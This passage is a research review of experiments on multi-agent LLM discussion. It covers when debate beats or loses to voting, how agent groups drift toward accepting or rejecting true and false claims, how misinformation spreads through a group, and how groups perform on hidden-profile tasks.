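Random copying can make a group less accurate even though its members on average do not become less accurate. Suppose three agents answer a true-or-false question and two are right at first. At each step, a randomly chosen agent copies another, until all three agree. When two agents disagree, each is equally likely to copy the other, so the expected share of right agents stays at 2/3. Because the agents end up either all right or all wrong, the group is right with probability 2/3, whereas a majority vote at the start would have been right for certain.

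Now suppose that each of the three agents starts out right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority vote is right if at least two agents are right, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. If the agents instead copy one another until they all agree, their shared answer is right with probability 0.6, the same as for a single agent. Voting after the copying doesn't help, because all three votes are then the same.

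Voting has this advantage only when agents are more likely to give the right answer than any other. If each agent is right with probability 0.4, voting produces the right answer with probability 0.352, compared with 0.4 for copying.

Copying beats the vote if agents have even a slight preference for right answers. If the wrong agent gives way 60 percent of the time when it meets a right one, a group with independent accuracy of 0.6 ends on the right answer with probability 0.693. The break-even point is about 55 percent. The GPT-4o agents showed a preference of about this size, adopting right answers more readily than wrong ones in a ratio of about 58 to 42, but their majority still did no better than it did under reflection.

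Other theorists have added such a preference to the fair-game model. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) gives each agent some ability to criticize answers privately, which raises its expected accuracy. But the total gain grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, while the agents' answers become more alike and voting adds less. This would explain why some groups improve early and then level off or decline. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a single response that strongly fits the true solution raises expected accuracy in the next round.

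*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer also rises if agents give more weight to confident peers and those peers are right more often. The requirement that confident peers be right more often may be hard to meet. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that after Qwen agents discussed math problems, their average stated confidence was 97.9 percent, and agents with right answers were only 2.4 points more confident than agents with wrong ones.

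### How well does the fair-game model fit?

Choi and colleagues compared voting with discussion among five agents on seven tasks. Averaged over the tasks, a vote on the agents' initial answers scored 76.9 percent with Qwen2.5-7B and 72.4 percent with Llama-3.1-8B, while the best of nine discussion setups scored 73.8 and 69.9 percent. Qwen's lower score with discussion came entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics. On the other five tasks, Qwen averaged 70.3 percent after two rounds of discussion in which every agent saw all the others' answers, slightly above the vote's 69.1 percent.

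They also tracked individual accuracy over five rounds of discussion and called the curves essentially flat. That description fits Qwen's results on four tasks, where accuracy changed by about a point or less, but on formal logic its accuracy fell from 49.4 to 40.5 percent. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent solved 81.4 percent of the problems alone, but the curve starts at 54.0 percent, which suggests that it omits a large loss in the first round of discussion. Cut-off responses could explain part of that loss, since agents had only 512 tokens. Whatever their cause, losses this large and systematic would not occur in a fair game.

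The results of a more direct test were closer to the prediction. For some logic discussions, the researchers ran the next round five times from the same state and compared average accuracy before and after that round. The differences ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 percentage points.

Whether discussion beats voting can depend on how a program extracts the agents' answers from their text. On school mathematics, Choi and colleagues first used the extraction method from the 2023 debate experiments, and discussion scored 75.3 percent against 67.0 percent for voting. When they asked agents to write the final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0 percent and discussion 88.7 percent. Some of the gains that early papers credited to debate may therefore have come from agents writing answers that were easier to extract in later rounds.

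Finally, they changed the rules to protect good answers. They used the answer key to freeze each agent as soon as it gave the right answer. This raised accuracy on logic from 50.0 to 68.3 percent after five rounds, but it would help even agents that guess, since each wrong agent gets another try. They also tried a rule that needs no key, in which agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority. This raised the seven-task average after five rounds from about 71 to 75.2 percent, still below the 76.9 percent from voting at the start.

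### Communities that moved toward the truth

*Physics of Agents* has the most extensive evidence that discussion moves groups toward the right answer. El and colleagues at Stanford and UC Santa Barbara simulated 9,600 communities of 32 agents over eight rounds, using four models. In 6,400 of the communities, the agents chose between two answers to a competition mathematics problem, and in the rest they judged political statements.

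For the mathematics problems, the researchers gave each agent expertise by showing it the worked solution to a different problem. They sampled each agent's answer five times per round and averaged the results into an opinion between −1 and 1. Agents then sent their neighbors a short message with an answer and one reason. Each link in the network was either friendly or unfriendly. Agents saw only the latest messages, sorted into separate inboxes for the two kinds of link.

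Most communities began with weak opinions. Over the rounds, opinions grew stronger, and communities moved toward either consensus or *polarization*, in which strongly committed camps oppose each other. Consensus became steadily more common. With all four models, more communities switched from a wrong majority to a right one than the reverse. The improvement was clearest for GPT-4o-mini, Gemma and Qwen.

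The researchers fitted a formula to the agents' changes of opinion. If h is the total pressure toward one answer, the agent gives that answer with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−h)), where h = g + Σⱼ wⱼ sⱼ

Here g is the agent's own leaning, estimated from its expertise and the question. The sum runs over its neighbors, sⱼ is 1 if neighbor j supports the answer and −1 if it supports the other, and wⱼ is the strength of neighbor j's influence. This is the same S-shaped rule that describes agents following a majority of letters, except that some neighbors can have more influence than others. The fitted influence was strong enough to make undecided communities unstable, and friendly links had much more influence than unfriendly ones, which favors consensus over polarization.

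In one version of their model, El and colleagues let a neighbor's influence depend on whether the neighbor's current answer was correct. The table shows sums of their fitted coefficients for the mathematics problems.

| Model | Friendly and right | Friendly and wrong | Unfriendly and right | Unfriendly and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.22 | 2.91 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.12 | 1.81 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
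| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

In every comparison, neighbors with the right answer influenced an agent more than neighbors with the wrong one. For an agent with no leaning of its own and two friendly neighbors, one right and one wrong, the formula gives a 58 percent chance of choosing the right answer with GPT-4o-mini or Llama, and 53 percent with Gemma.

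These weights do not prove that agents recognize a good argument when they read one. Suppose an agent has n friendly neighbors, k of them right, and right neighbors pull harder by d. If w is the average strength of the two pulls, the total pressure toward the right answer is

w(2k − n) + dn/2

The first term is the effect that equally strong neighbors would have. The second doesn't depend on how many neighbors are right, so it acts like a constant push toward the truth. An agent that partly solved the problem itself would show the same pattern, unless g already captured that ability.

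The improvement over round 0 also includes the effect of extra computation. The researchers did not run a reflection control, and they acknowledge that models often do better with more computation and that their communities probably benefited. The 6,400 communities also shared 40 mathematics problems, so the sample varies more in its discussions than in its questions.

The agents' different expertise may matter too. Copies of a model with the same prompt can learn little from one another, whereas these agents could share a method that their neighbors lacked, much as agents can share evidence when each holds part of it. The same kind of exchange can also move a community in a consistent direction when no answer is correct, as when three of the four models drifted to the right on political statements.

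### Small gains and more shared mistakes

In MAD Bench, Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of discussion raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 88.0 to 89.2 percent with Qwen3.5-9B and by the same 1.2 points with Gemma-4-E4B. With Llama-3.1-8B it rose from 77.3 to 77.8 percent, but the confidence interval for that gain includes zero. Compared with reflection, in which agents answer again alone, discussion clearly improved accuracy only for Llama, whose agents got worse after reflection.

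Llama's overall result combines two opposite changes. Its accuracy rose from 73.9 to 78.1 percent on safety questions, where the right response is often to refuse or comply, but fell from 75.7 to 71.6 percent on knowledge and reasoning questions.

With every model, agents unanimously agreed on a wrong answer more often after discussion than after reflection. The difference was 3.1 percentage points with Qwen, 3.6 with Gemma and 7.4 with Llama. With Llama, the rate on knowledge and reasoning questions doubled from 11.0 to 22.9 percent.

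Discussion can make more groups unanimously wrong without making more majorities wrong. If a group has two wrong agents and one right one, its majority is wrong before and after the right agent gives in, but an observer can no longer see the disagreement that could have signaled an error. When the initial majority was wrong, Qwen and Llama groups became unanimous on that same answer 76 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for Qwen and 43 percent for Llama in the reflection control.

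If agents copied one another at random, groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous would settle on the initial majority's answer 67 percent of the time. If every agent always joined the majority, they would do so 100 percent of the time. Batra and colleagues observed 73 percent with Llama, 76 percent with Qwen and 83 percent with Gemma. These groups mostly settled on the initial majority's answer, which was usually right when the model was good at the task.

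### Discussions that lowered accuracy

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested ten three-agent groups, some of which combined different models. They compared each group's vote before discussion (round 0) with its vote after two rounds of discussion, using five samples of 100 questions per task. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Group | Common sense | Exam questions | School mathematics |
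|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT-4o-mini | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| 3 Llama-3.1-8B | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| 3 Mistral-7B | −5.0 | −9.2 | +2.8 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | −0.8 | −1.6 | +1.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | −3.0 | −7.0 | −2.4 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | −6.6 | −12.0 | +3.8 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

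Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common sense. Many of the changes are small relative to the standard errors of about two points on each score, so the consistent drop on common sense is more convincing than any single comparison. More agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents with the right answer were most likely to switch when no peer agreed with them.

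The researchers then told agents to maximize a payoff that they would earn only for correct answers. This did not reliably reduce the harmful changes, and in many cases they became more common. Agents that abandon right answers may therefore believe the new ones, in which case telling them to be correct would not fix the problem.

Some of the initial votes in mixed groups were decided without a majority. A single Mistral agent solved 34.2 percent of the mathematics problems, so at least one of two such agents could be right on at most about 68 percent. In a group of two Mistral agents and one GPT agent, a correct majority requires at least one Mistral agent to be right, yet this group scored 90.2 percent by voting. The scoring must often have used GPT's answer when all three disagreed. If the two Mistral agents then agreed on a wrong answer during discussion, they could outvote GPT, and accuracy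 would fall partly because of how the scoring broke ties.

Wynn and colleagues had no reflection control, so their agents might have lost some right answers just by answering again. Bertalanič and Fortuna addressed this by comparing discussion with reflection and with irrelevant messages in groups of ten agents. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of individual agents and of the group's vote two rounds after round 0.

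| Task and model | Discussion: agents | Discussion: vote | Reflection: agents | Reflection: vote | Irrelevant messages: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| Math, Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Math, Ministral-3-8B | 14.4 | 20.7 | 37.3 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| Exam, Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| Exam, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 | 43.7 |
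| Exam, Ministral-3-8B | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

Reflection beat discussion by vote in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be due to chance. A token limit that cut off Ministral's answers largely caused its collapse on math.

The first two rows show the same loss as the copying example. Individual Qwen and Llama agents did better on math after discussion than after reflection, but their groups did worse. Voting raised the accuracy of Qwen agents by 7.0 points after reflection but by only 2.7 points after discussion. The agents' mistakes coincided more often after discussion, so voting could correct fewer of them.

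Bertalanič and Fortuna also counted how often at least one agent had the right answer. For Qwen on the exam, this was 74.3 percent of the time after discussion, while the vote was right 60.7 percent of the time. They interpret the difference as knowledge that the group had but discarded. Some of it may be luck, because if ten agents guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 94 percent of the time.

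### Which conditions separate gains from losses?

Whether discussion appears to help depends most clearly on what it is compared with. In round 0, at least one of the ten Qwen agents solved the math problem 39.7 percent of the time, so an initial vote could have scored at most 39.7 percent. After discussion, the vote scored 58.8 percent, which was at least 19 points higher but 2.2 points below the reflection control. Without that control, a researcher would have credited the conversation with an improvement that the agents could have made alone. Results such as those in *Physics of Agents* could also be explained this way.

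The mix of abilities in a group also seems to matter, though the evidence is less certain. In tests by Wynn and colleagues, the accuracy of groups of GPT-4o-mini agents barely changed, while adding a Mistral agent to two Llama agents led to lower accuracy on every task. In *SLMJury* (2026), which had small models judge answers, a group of three different models scored 84.5 percent after debating, below the 87.8 percent that its best member achieved alone. But a GPT agent with two Llama agents improved on exams and mathematics, so a weaker majority does not always make a group less accurate.

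Results conflict on whether discussion helps with mathematics. In Wynn and colleagues' table, six of the ten groups improved on school mathematics and none improved on common sense, which fits the idea that agents can check a calculation more easily than a judgment. But Choi and colleagues found that Qwen's biggest losses from discussion were in arithmetic and school mathematics. The two studies used different models, prompts and ways of reading answers, any of which could explain the conflict.

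Longer discussions rarely help much. In a pilot test on 50 difficult science questions, *When Order Matters* (2026) found that accuracy and unanimity both rose until about round 4 and then leveled off. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found no steady improvement with more rounds, and a slight decline on one set of mathematics problems. Accuracy on that set rose unevenly from 53.4 percent with two agents to 56.6 percent with six, but part of that gain may come from having more votes rather than from discussion.

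Nearly all these tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters or older commercial models. Stronger models may be better at spotting a peer's mistake, but they start with fewer mistakes to correct. Choi and colleagues ran three GPT-4 agents on four tasks and found that accuracy after discussion stayed within about 1.5 points of the initial vote.

A promising explanation is that discussion helps when agents have something to teach one another, but no experiment has tested this directly. The communities that moved toward the truth had varied expertise, and most groups that gained little or lost accuracy were copies with identical prompts. But these experiments also differed in group size, number of answer options and controls. An experimenter could test the explanation by giving half the communities 32 different worked solutions and the other half 32 copies of the same one, then running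 a reflection control for both.

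## Do groups settle on false claims as readily as on true ones?

A group that accepts every claim will look both agreeable and accurate if tested only on true ones. Most of the accuracy tests described so far can't detect this habit, because their agents choose among several answers, none of which means "yes". To detect it, an experimenter has to test both true and false claims and report how often the group accepts and rejects each kind.

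| | Group accepts the claim | Group rejects the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claim is true | Correct acceptance | Wrong rejection |
| Claim is false | Wrong acceptance | Correct rejection |

Suppose two populations of agents each judge 100 true and 100 false claims, and reach unanimity on every one. The first accepts 95 of the true claims and 90 of the false ones, while the second accepts 80 of the true claims and 15 of the false ones. The first does better on true claims, but over all 200 claims it is right 105 times, barely better than chance, and the second is right 165 times. A claim that the first population accepts is true 51 percent of the time (95 of 185), compared with 84 percent for the second (80 of 95). The consensus rate doesn't reflect this difference, because it is 100 percent for both populations.

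### Small drifts that add up

Dhayalkar tested eight models with public weights and at most 9 billion parameters on 45 claims, some true, some false and some unsettled. In each exchange, an agent with an assigned credence read another participant's credence, then gave a new credence of its own. Each model completed 8,820 exchanges, one for each combination of 49 pairs of credences, four wordings and the 45 claims. Each also completed 315 runs without a message, for a total of 73,080 runs across the eight models.

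Drift shows up when two agents read each other. Suppose one starts at 0.20 and moves to 0.45 after reading 0.80, and the other starts at 0.80 and moves to 0.65 after reading 0.20. They are now closer together, but their mean has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, so this exchange has a drift of 0.05. If f(x, y) is the new credence of an agent that held x and read y, the drift is

b = [f(x, y) + f(y, x)] / 2 − (x + y) / 2

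Two agents that average with equal weights always have a drift of zero. If every round instead adds the same positive b to the group's mean credence m, then after T rounds

m(T) = min {1, m(0) + Tb}

A group that starts at 0.3 with a drift of 0.05 per round reaches 1 after 14 rounds, since 0.3 + 14 × 0.05 = 1. The group therefore becomes certain of the claim even if it is false, and a lower start only delays this.

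The table shows each model's average drift and the side on which most of its simulated populations of 10,000 agents ended up when they discussed false claims.

| Model | Drift on true claims | Drift on false claims | Simulated populations on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.229 | +0.248 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.100 | +0.096 | Believe |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.003 | −0.070 | Reject |
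| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.069 | −0.025 | Believe |
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.102 | −0.015 | Believe |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.107 | −0.040 | Reject |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.187 | −0.088 | Reject |
| Mistral-7B | +0.050 | −0.084 | Reject |

Qwen2.5-1.5B's credence drifted upward almost equally on true and false claims, so its agents were agreeing with whatever claim they discussed. Llama-3.1-8B drifted up on true claims and down on false ones, and real groups of 12 Llama agents finished with a mean credence of 0.14 in false claims. Qwen2.5-3B also rejected false claims, but its real groups ended below 0.5 on the true claim as well, which is a wrong rejection in the terms of the first table. Mistral's real groups finished at 0.47 on false claims, closer to indecision than to rejection.

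Discussion may have contributed little to Llama's better result. Its agents ended outside the range of the two credences in 41.4 percent of exchanges, which averaging cannot produce. But they ended outside that range in the direction opposite to their movement without any message in only 3.7 percent of exchanges. Much of the drift could therefore be a return to the model's prior credences about these well-known facts and myths, as happened with some larger models on settled facts in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*

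### Networks, wording and stubborn agents

In the simulations, each agent read one random neighbor per round for 30 rounds. Dhayalkar ran 1,620 simulations per model, varying the network, the starting mean, the claim and the share of stubborn agents. Differences in connectivity alone explained none of the variation in the final mean. In the real groups, changing the network moved the final credence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82. Networks may matter more in other groups, because no well-connected agent here started with an unusual opinion.

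The wording of messages mattered much more. Simulated Qwen2.5-3B populations ended at a mean final credence of 0.45 with the short neutral message, 0.30 with the confident one and 0.61 with the hesitant one. The long neutral message gave 0.50, so length explains little of the difference. For seven of the eight models, final credence was lower with the confident wording than with the neutral one. These means combine true, false and unsettled claims, so they don't show whether any wording helped agents tell true claims from false ones.

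Making 10 percent of the agents stubborn moved the final mean by at most 0.15, but it cut the rate at which groups met the rule for consensus from 91.4 to 70.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 100 percent to zero for Llama. Dhayalkar concludes that stubborn agents fragment a population without persuading the other agents.

Part of this effect comes from the definition of consensus, which required a standard deviation below 0.12. The stubborn agents always held a credence of 0.95. If all the others agreed on 0.30, the standard deviation would be 0.3 × 0.65 ≈ 0.20, so the run would fail the test even though 90 percent of the agents had the same opinion. The stubborn agents also defended every claim, including the false ones, so the simulations don't show whether a few agents that firmly reject a falsehood could stop others from accepting it.

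### How well does the drift argument hold up?

The formula for accumulated drift assumes that b stays constant, but an agent at 0.9 has less room to rise than one at 0.3. Suppose the drift in each round is a tenth of the distance to 0.8. A group at 0.3 rises by 0.05 in the first round, but it reaches only 0.69 after 14 rounds and never passes 0.8. Drift also seems to weaken in Dhayalkar's simulations. At a constant 0.1 per round, Qwen2.5-1.5B populations would reach 1 within seven rounds from any of the starting means, yet their average after 30 rounds with the neutral wording was 0.90. A positive average drift therefore does not prove that a group will become certain, because that depends on the drift at the credence the group has reached.

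Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B break the expected pattern more directly. Their average drift on false claims was slightly negative, yet 83 and 88 percent of their simulated runs on those claims ended in belief, and their real groups finished at 0.73 and 0.79. Dhayalkar attributes this to the models' overall upward drift, but drift on true claims can't move a group that is discussing a false one.

The averages probably describe different conditions from those in the real groups. They cover 15 false claims and four wordings, while the real groups discussed only two of those claims, that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and that humans use only 10 percent of their brains, and always used the neutral wording. For both models, simulated populations ended much higher with the neutral wording (0.76 and 0.81) than with the confident or hesitant one (0.48 to 0.53), so an average over all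 four wordings would understate the drift in the real groups.

The small number of claims also limits the comparison between true and false ones. The only true claim discussed was that water expands when it freezes. Only 20 of each model's 80 real groups discussed it, and a different true claim might have given a different result.

The populations of 10,000 add precision but little independent evidence. Running that many real agents would have cost too much, so Dhayalkar recorded the new credence for each of the 49 pairs and interpolated between them. This fitted rule predicted real agents' next credences better than DeGroot's averaging, which had errors 1.3 to 4 times as large. Small errors can still build up over 30 rounds, though, and the real groups ran for only eight. The agents also exchanged only numbers, without reasons that might have exposed a myth.

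### Turning a false claim into a true one

Testing a claim's negation can separate the effect of the claim's wording from the effect of its truth. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, Fukushima (2026) did this with groups of 32 agents running Llama-3.1-8B. The agents judged claims about climate change for eight rounds, and each agent read short messages from roughly three to ten others. Fukushima assigned the starting answers and chose four false claims on which the model was close to undecided.

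The groups mostly accepted the false claims. Even when 24 of the 32 agents began by correctly rejecting a claim, the correct side won in only 28 to 45 percent of runs. Fukushima then rewrote each claim to deny what it had asserted, such as changing "a non-problem, or even a benefit" to "a problem, and not a benefit". Groups accepted these true claims too, so the average share of agents with the right answer at the end was between 98 and 100 percent, compared with between 0 and 43 percent for the originals. The underlying facts had not changed, so the agents were accepting whatever the claim asserted.

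Fukushima also tested three other true claims, and groups moved toward accepting them regardless of how many agents began with the right answer, even when only four of the 32 did. A researcher who had tested only true claims might have concluded that a small, well-informed minority can persuade a group.

Tests of single agents help explain the result. A message affirming a claim moved a Llama agent about 1.44 times as strongly as a message denying it. On the four original claims, the agents leaned slightly toward the right answer, equivalent to choosing it 54 to 63 percent of the time with no messages to read. That lean was too weak to offset the stronger effect of the affirming messages.

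This seems to contradict Dhayalkar, whose Llama-3.1-8B groups rejected false claims. The most likely reason is the choice of claims. Dhayalkar used famous myths, to which the model probably gives firm answers, whereas Fukushima deliberately selected claims to which it did not. A tendency to say yes would then decide the outcome mainly when the model has no firm answer. The message formats also differed, so this explanation needs a test in which the same groups discuss both kinds of claim.

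Not all models show this tendency. Groups running Qwen3-8B rejected one true claim whenever fewer than 62.5 percent of their agents started by accepting it, which a habit of agreement can't explain. A single agent running the larger Llama-3.3-70B always rejected the four original claims, always accepted three of the four rewrites, and was nearly undecided on the fourth. Fukushima ran no groups with that model.

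Fukushima also reanalyzed the mathematics discussions from *Physics of Agents*, where neighbors with the right answer had seemed to influence agents more. In the reanalysis, messages for the right answer had about as much influence as messages for the wrong one in all four models (1.06 times as much for GPT-4o-mini, with a confidence interval that included 1). Agents instead leaned toward the right answer by a constant amount, whatever their neighbors wrote. This supports the explanation that the agents partly solved the problems themselves.

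### One agent with false information

False claims can also enter a group through an agent that has read something misleading and repeats it in good faith. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or three agents in groups of three. Any other agents received only the question, and no agent was told to deceive. The questions covered common sense, moral judgment and facts that take several steps to find. The agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

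A relevant false passage lowered a lone agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant passages and empty filler usually changed it by no more than 6 points, so the damage came from the false content rather than the extra text. For the discussions, Becker and colleagues kept only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to the wrong answer. These passages are unusually effective, so the results overstate the harm that an average one would do.

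The researchers compared each discussion with a vote among three agents that answered separately, with the same number having read the passage. With one misinformed agent, discussion was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse. Two agents that haven't read the passage and answer correctly will always outvote a misinformed one, but in a discussion it can persuade them. With two or three misinformed agents, the vote did badly and discussion was usually better, by up to 24 points when the discussing agents also voted at the end.

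The false answer spread because misinformed agents disagreed with their peers more often than uninformed agents did, which gave them more opportunities to change their peers' answers. In the first round, a misinformed agent disagreed with a given peer in 50 to 93 percent of cases, compared with 7 to 39 percent for an uninformed agent. When an uninformed agent faced a peer with a different answer, it was no more likely to adopt that answer if the peer was misinformed, and between the first two rounds it was usually less likely to.

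Speaking order also mattered. The group gave the false answer in 24 to 62 percent of cases when the misinformed agent spoke last in each round, but in at most 17 percent when it spoke first. In the version without a vote, the last speaker's answer counted as the group's, so a misinformed agent who spoke last decided the outcome.

Becker and colleagues also ran discussions with a true passage, allowing a rare comparison of true and false information. On common-sense questions, giving the true passage to one agent produced 48 to 81 percent of the improvement from giving it to all three. Giving the false passage to one agent produced only 25 to 28 percent of the loss from giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and with GLM it disappeared.

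True information thus seems to spread more readily, but these are shares of different totals. In an invented example, accuracy is 80 percent with no passage, 95 percent when all three agents read the true one, and 45 percent when all three read the false one. If one true passage produces 60 percent of the 15-point gain and one false passage produces 26 percent of the 35-point loss, each changes accuracy by about 9 points.

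A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable had a clearer benefit. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy by up to 18 points under voting. When they had read the true passage or no passage, accuracy changed by between −6 and +3 points, and none of these changes was statistically clear. The warning therefore made agents less likely to accept false information, without an obvious increase in how often they rejected true information. Adding an agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never helped, perhaps because the others had already stated their answers.

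The effects are larger when an agent spreads the false claim on purpose. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent promoted an invented claim to five others through messages and articles on a simulated web. The others could publish their own articles once they accepted the claim. Across ten models and 540 claims, agents accepted at most 9.1 percent of the claims when asked directly, but after ten rounds between 33.7 and 96.0 percent of the honest agents accepted them. Removing the promoter halfway through hardly changed the result. *Believed but Not Said* (2026) reports that honest agents can also come to accept a persistent false claim privately. Most earlier studies that separated agents' private answers from their public ones had found instead that agents agreed in discussion but kept or returned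 to their own view in private.

Yu and colleagues tested no true claims, so they measured only how often agents accept false ones. Claude Sonnet 5 agents accepted 35.1 percent of the invented claims and Qwen3-32B agents accepted 94.5 percent. The Claude agents may be better at recognizing falsehoods, or they may be more skeptical of every unfamiliar claim. Believing several articles about a new product can be reasonable when nothing contradicts them, but that doesn't justify the Qwen models' acceptance of 82.4 percent of the claims that the researchers had classed as impossible.

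### Do groups agree faster on true claims?

No published experiment appears to have compared how long groups take to agree on true claims and on false ones. Yu and colleagues measured speed only for false claims. When some Qwen agents came to accept a false claim after the first round, the last of them did so in round 3.7 on average in a network of two communities, and in round 5.1 when every agent read all the others.

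Other experiments relate the speed of agreement to whether the group ended up right. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, 24.3 percent of debates ended after one round, and the longer debates contained most of the failures, probably because easy questions produce both quick agreement and right answers. Still, quick agreement is not a reliable sign of truth. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), groups that stopped early because they agreed were right between 67.9 and 94.9 percent of the time. In *Completing Missing Annotation*, where agents judged whether documents were relevant to a search, debating beyond two rounds pushed the unresolved cases toward a wrong verdict of "irrelevant".

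*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object had ended up, and a key witness either told the truth or lied. With an honest witness, 61.7 percent of groups had a majority for the true location before discussion and 72.5 percent did after three rounds. With a lying witness, the share with a majority for the false location rose by 15.8 points over the same three rounds, to roughly 43 percent. A larger share of the false agreement therefore formed during discussion. But groups with a lying witness also heard an honest witness who contradicted the lie, and conflicting testimony would slow agreement on any answer.

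Dhayalkar's drift figures yield a testable prediction. If drift stayed constant, a Llama-3.1-8B group starting at a credence of 0.5 would need three rounds to become certain of a true claim (0.5 / 0.187 ≈ 2.7) and six to rule out a false one (0.5 / 0.088 ≈ 5.7). A Qwen2.5-1.5B group would become certain of either kind of claim in about five rounds. Drift probably weakens over successive rounds, so the exact numbers will be wrong, but the difference between the two models should remain. The earlier protocol, which pairs a true and a false version of each fact, could test this if both versions began from the same credences.

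## What happens when each agent holds only part of the evidence?

Discussion should be most useful when each agent has information the others lack. For example, one agent may monitor network logs and another hardware sensors, when explaining a system failure requires both. Neither agent can find the answer alone, so they can't reach it by voting before discussion (round 0).

Psychologists study this situation with the *hidden-profile task*, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In this task, the facts that every group member knows favor a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the members. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 25 years of such experiments, which found that human groups talked mostly about facts that every member already knew and chose the right option less often than groups whose members all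 had all the facts.

### How a group agrees too early

Suppose three agents must choose a hall for a conference, and each fact counts as one point for a hall.

| Fact | Point for | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash is the cheapest | Ash | knows | knows | knows |
| Ash is next to the station | Ash | knows | knows | knows |
| Ash has free parking | Ash | knows | knows | knows |
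| Birch has a good kitchen | Birch | knows | knows | knows |
| Cedar has a garden | Cedar | knows | knows | knows |
| Cedar has step-free access | Cedar | knows | | |
| Cedar has the best sound system | Cedar | | knows | |
| Cedar charges no cancellation fee | Cedar | | | knows |

Each agent alone counts three points for Ash, two for Cedar and one for Birch. All eight facts together give Cedar four points and Ash three. The group needs all three private facts to put Cedar ahead, since two of them only produce a tie with Ash.

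All three agents choose Ash in round 0. If Agent 1 then recommends Ash because it is cheap and near the station, the other two have good reason to agree, since they know both facts and also chose Ash. After three turns the group is unanimous, no one has mentioned Cedar, and nothing in the conversation suggests that a fact is missing.

Shared facts would come up more often than private ones even if agents chose what to mention at random. If each of three agents mentions each fact it knows with probability 0.3, a given shared fact comes up 66 percent of the time (1 − 0.7³) and a given private fact 30 percent of the time. All three private facts come up in the same discussion only 2.7 percent of the time.

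Exchanging credences instead of facts would not solve the problem. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) describes two agents that have to decide whether a customer received the right connector. One knows which of two equally likely types the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Each correctly gives a credence of 0.5 that the types match, so the agents learn nothing from each other's credences, but they can settle the question by telling each other the types. In a fuller version of this task, a formula that combined the agents' probabilities got 44 of 60 cases right, and a model that read the underlying facts got all 60. Sharing probabilities is enough when the agents' observations are independent given the answer, as with separate noisy sensors.

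### HiddenBench

Li, Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks. They wrote three tasks themselves, adapted five from experiments with people, and selected 57 from another 200 that GPT-4.1 proposed. To choose the 57, they had GPT-4.1 agents answer each proposed task without discussion, in ten sessions with all the facts and ten with the facts divided among the agents. They kept a task if accuracy was at least 80 percent with all the facts and at most 20 percent with the facts divided.

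In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a village. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge by itself, but together they do. Two other private facts rule out a tunnel in the same way, leaving North Hill as the right answer.

The table shows the percentage of individual answers that were right.

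| Group | Before discussion | After discussion | With all facts, before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 3 tasks | 12.5 | 38.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-4.1, the same 3 tasks | 0.8 | 23.3 | 73.3 |
| 15 models, 65 tasks | 8.2 to 21.7 | 30.1 on average | 80.7 on average |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro (the best), 65 tasks | 21.7 | 67.1 | 98.1 |

The people chatted in groups of four for 15 minutes and earned money for right answers. Their discussions closed 54 percent of the gap between starting accuracy and accuracy with all the facts, compared with 31 percent for GPT-4.1. The study involved only 24 human groups, so the size of this difference is uncertain.

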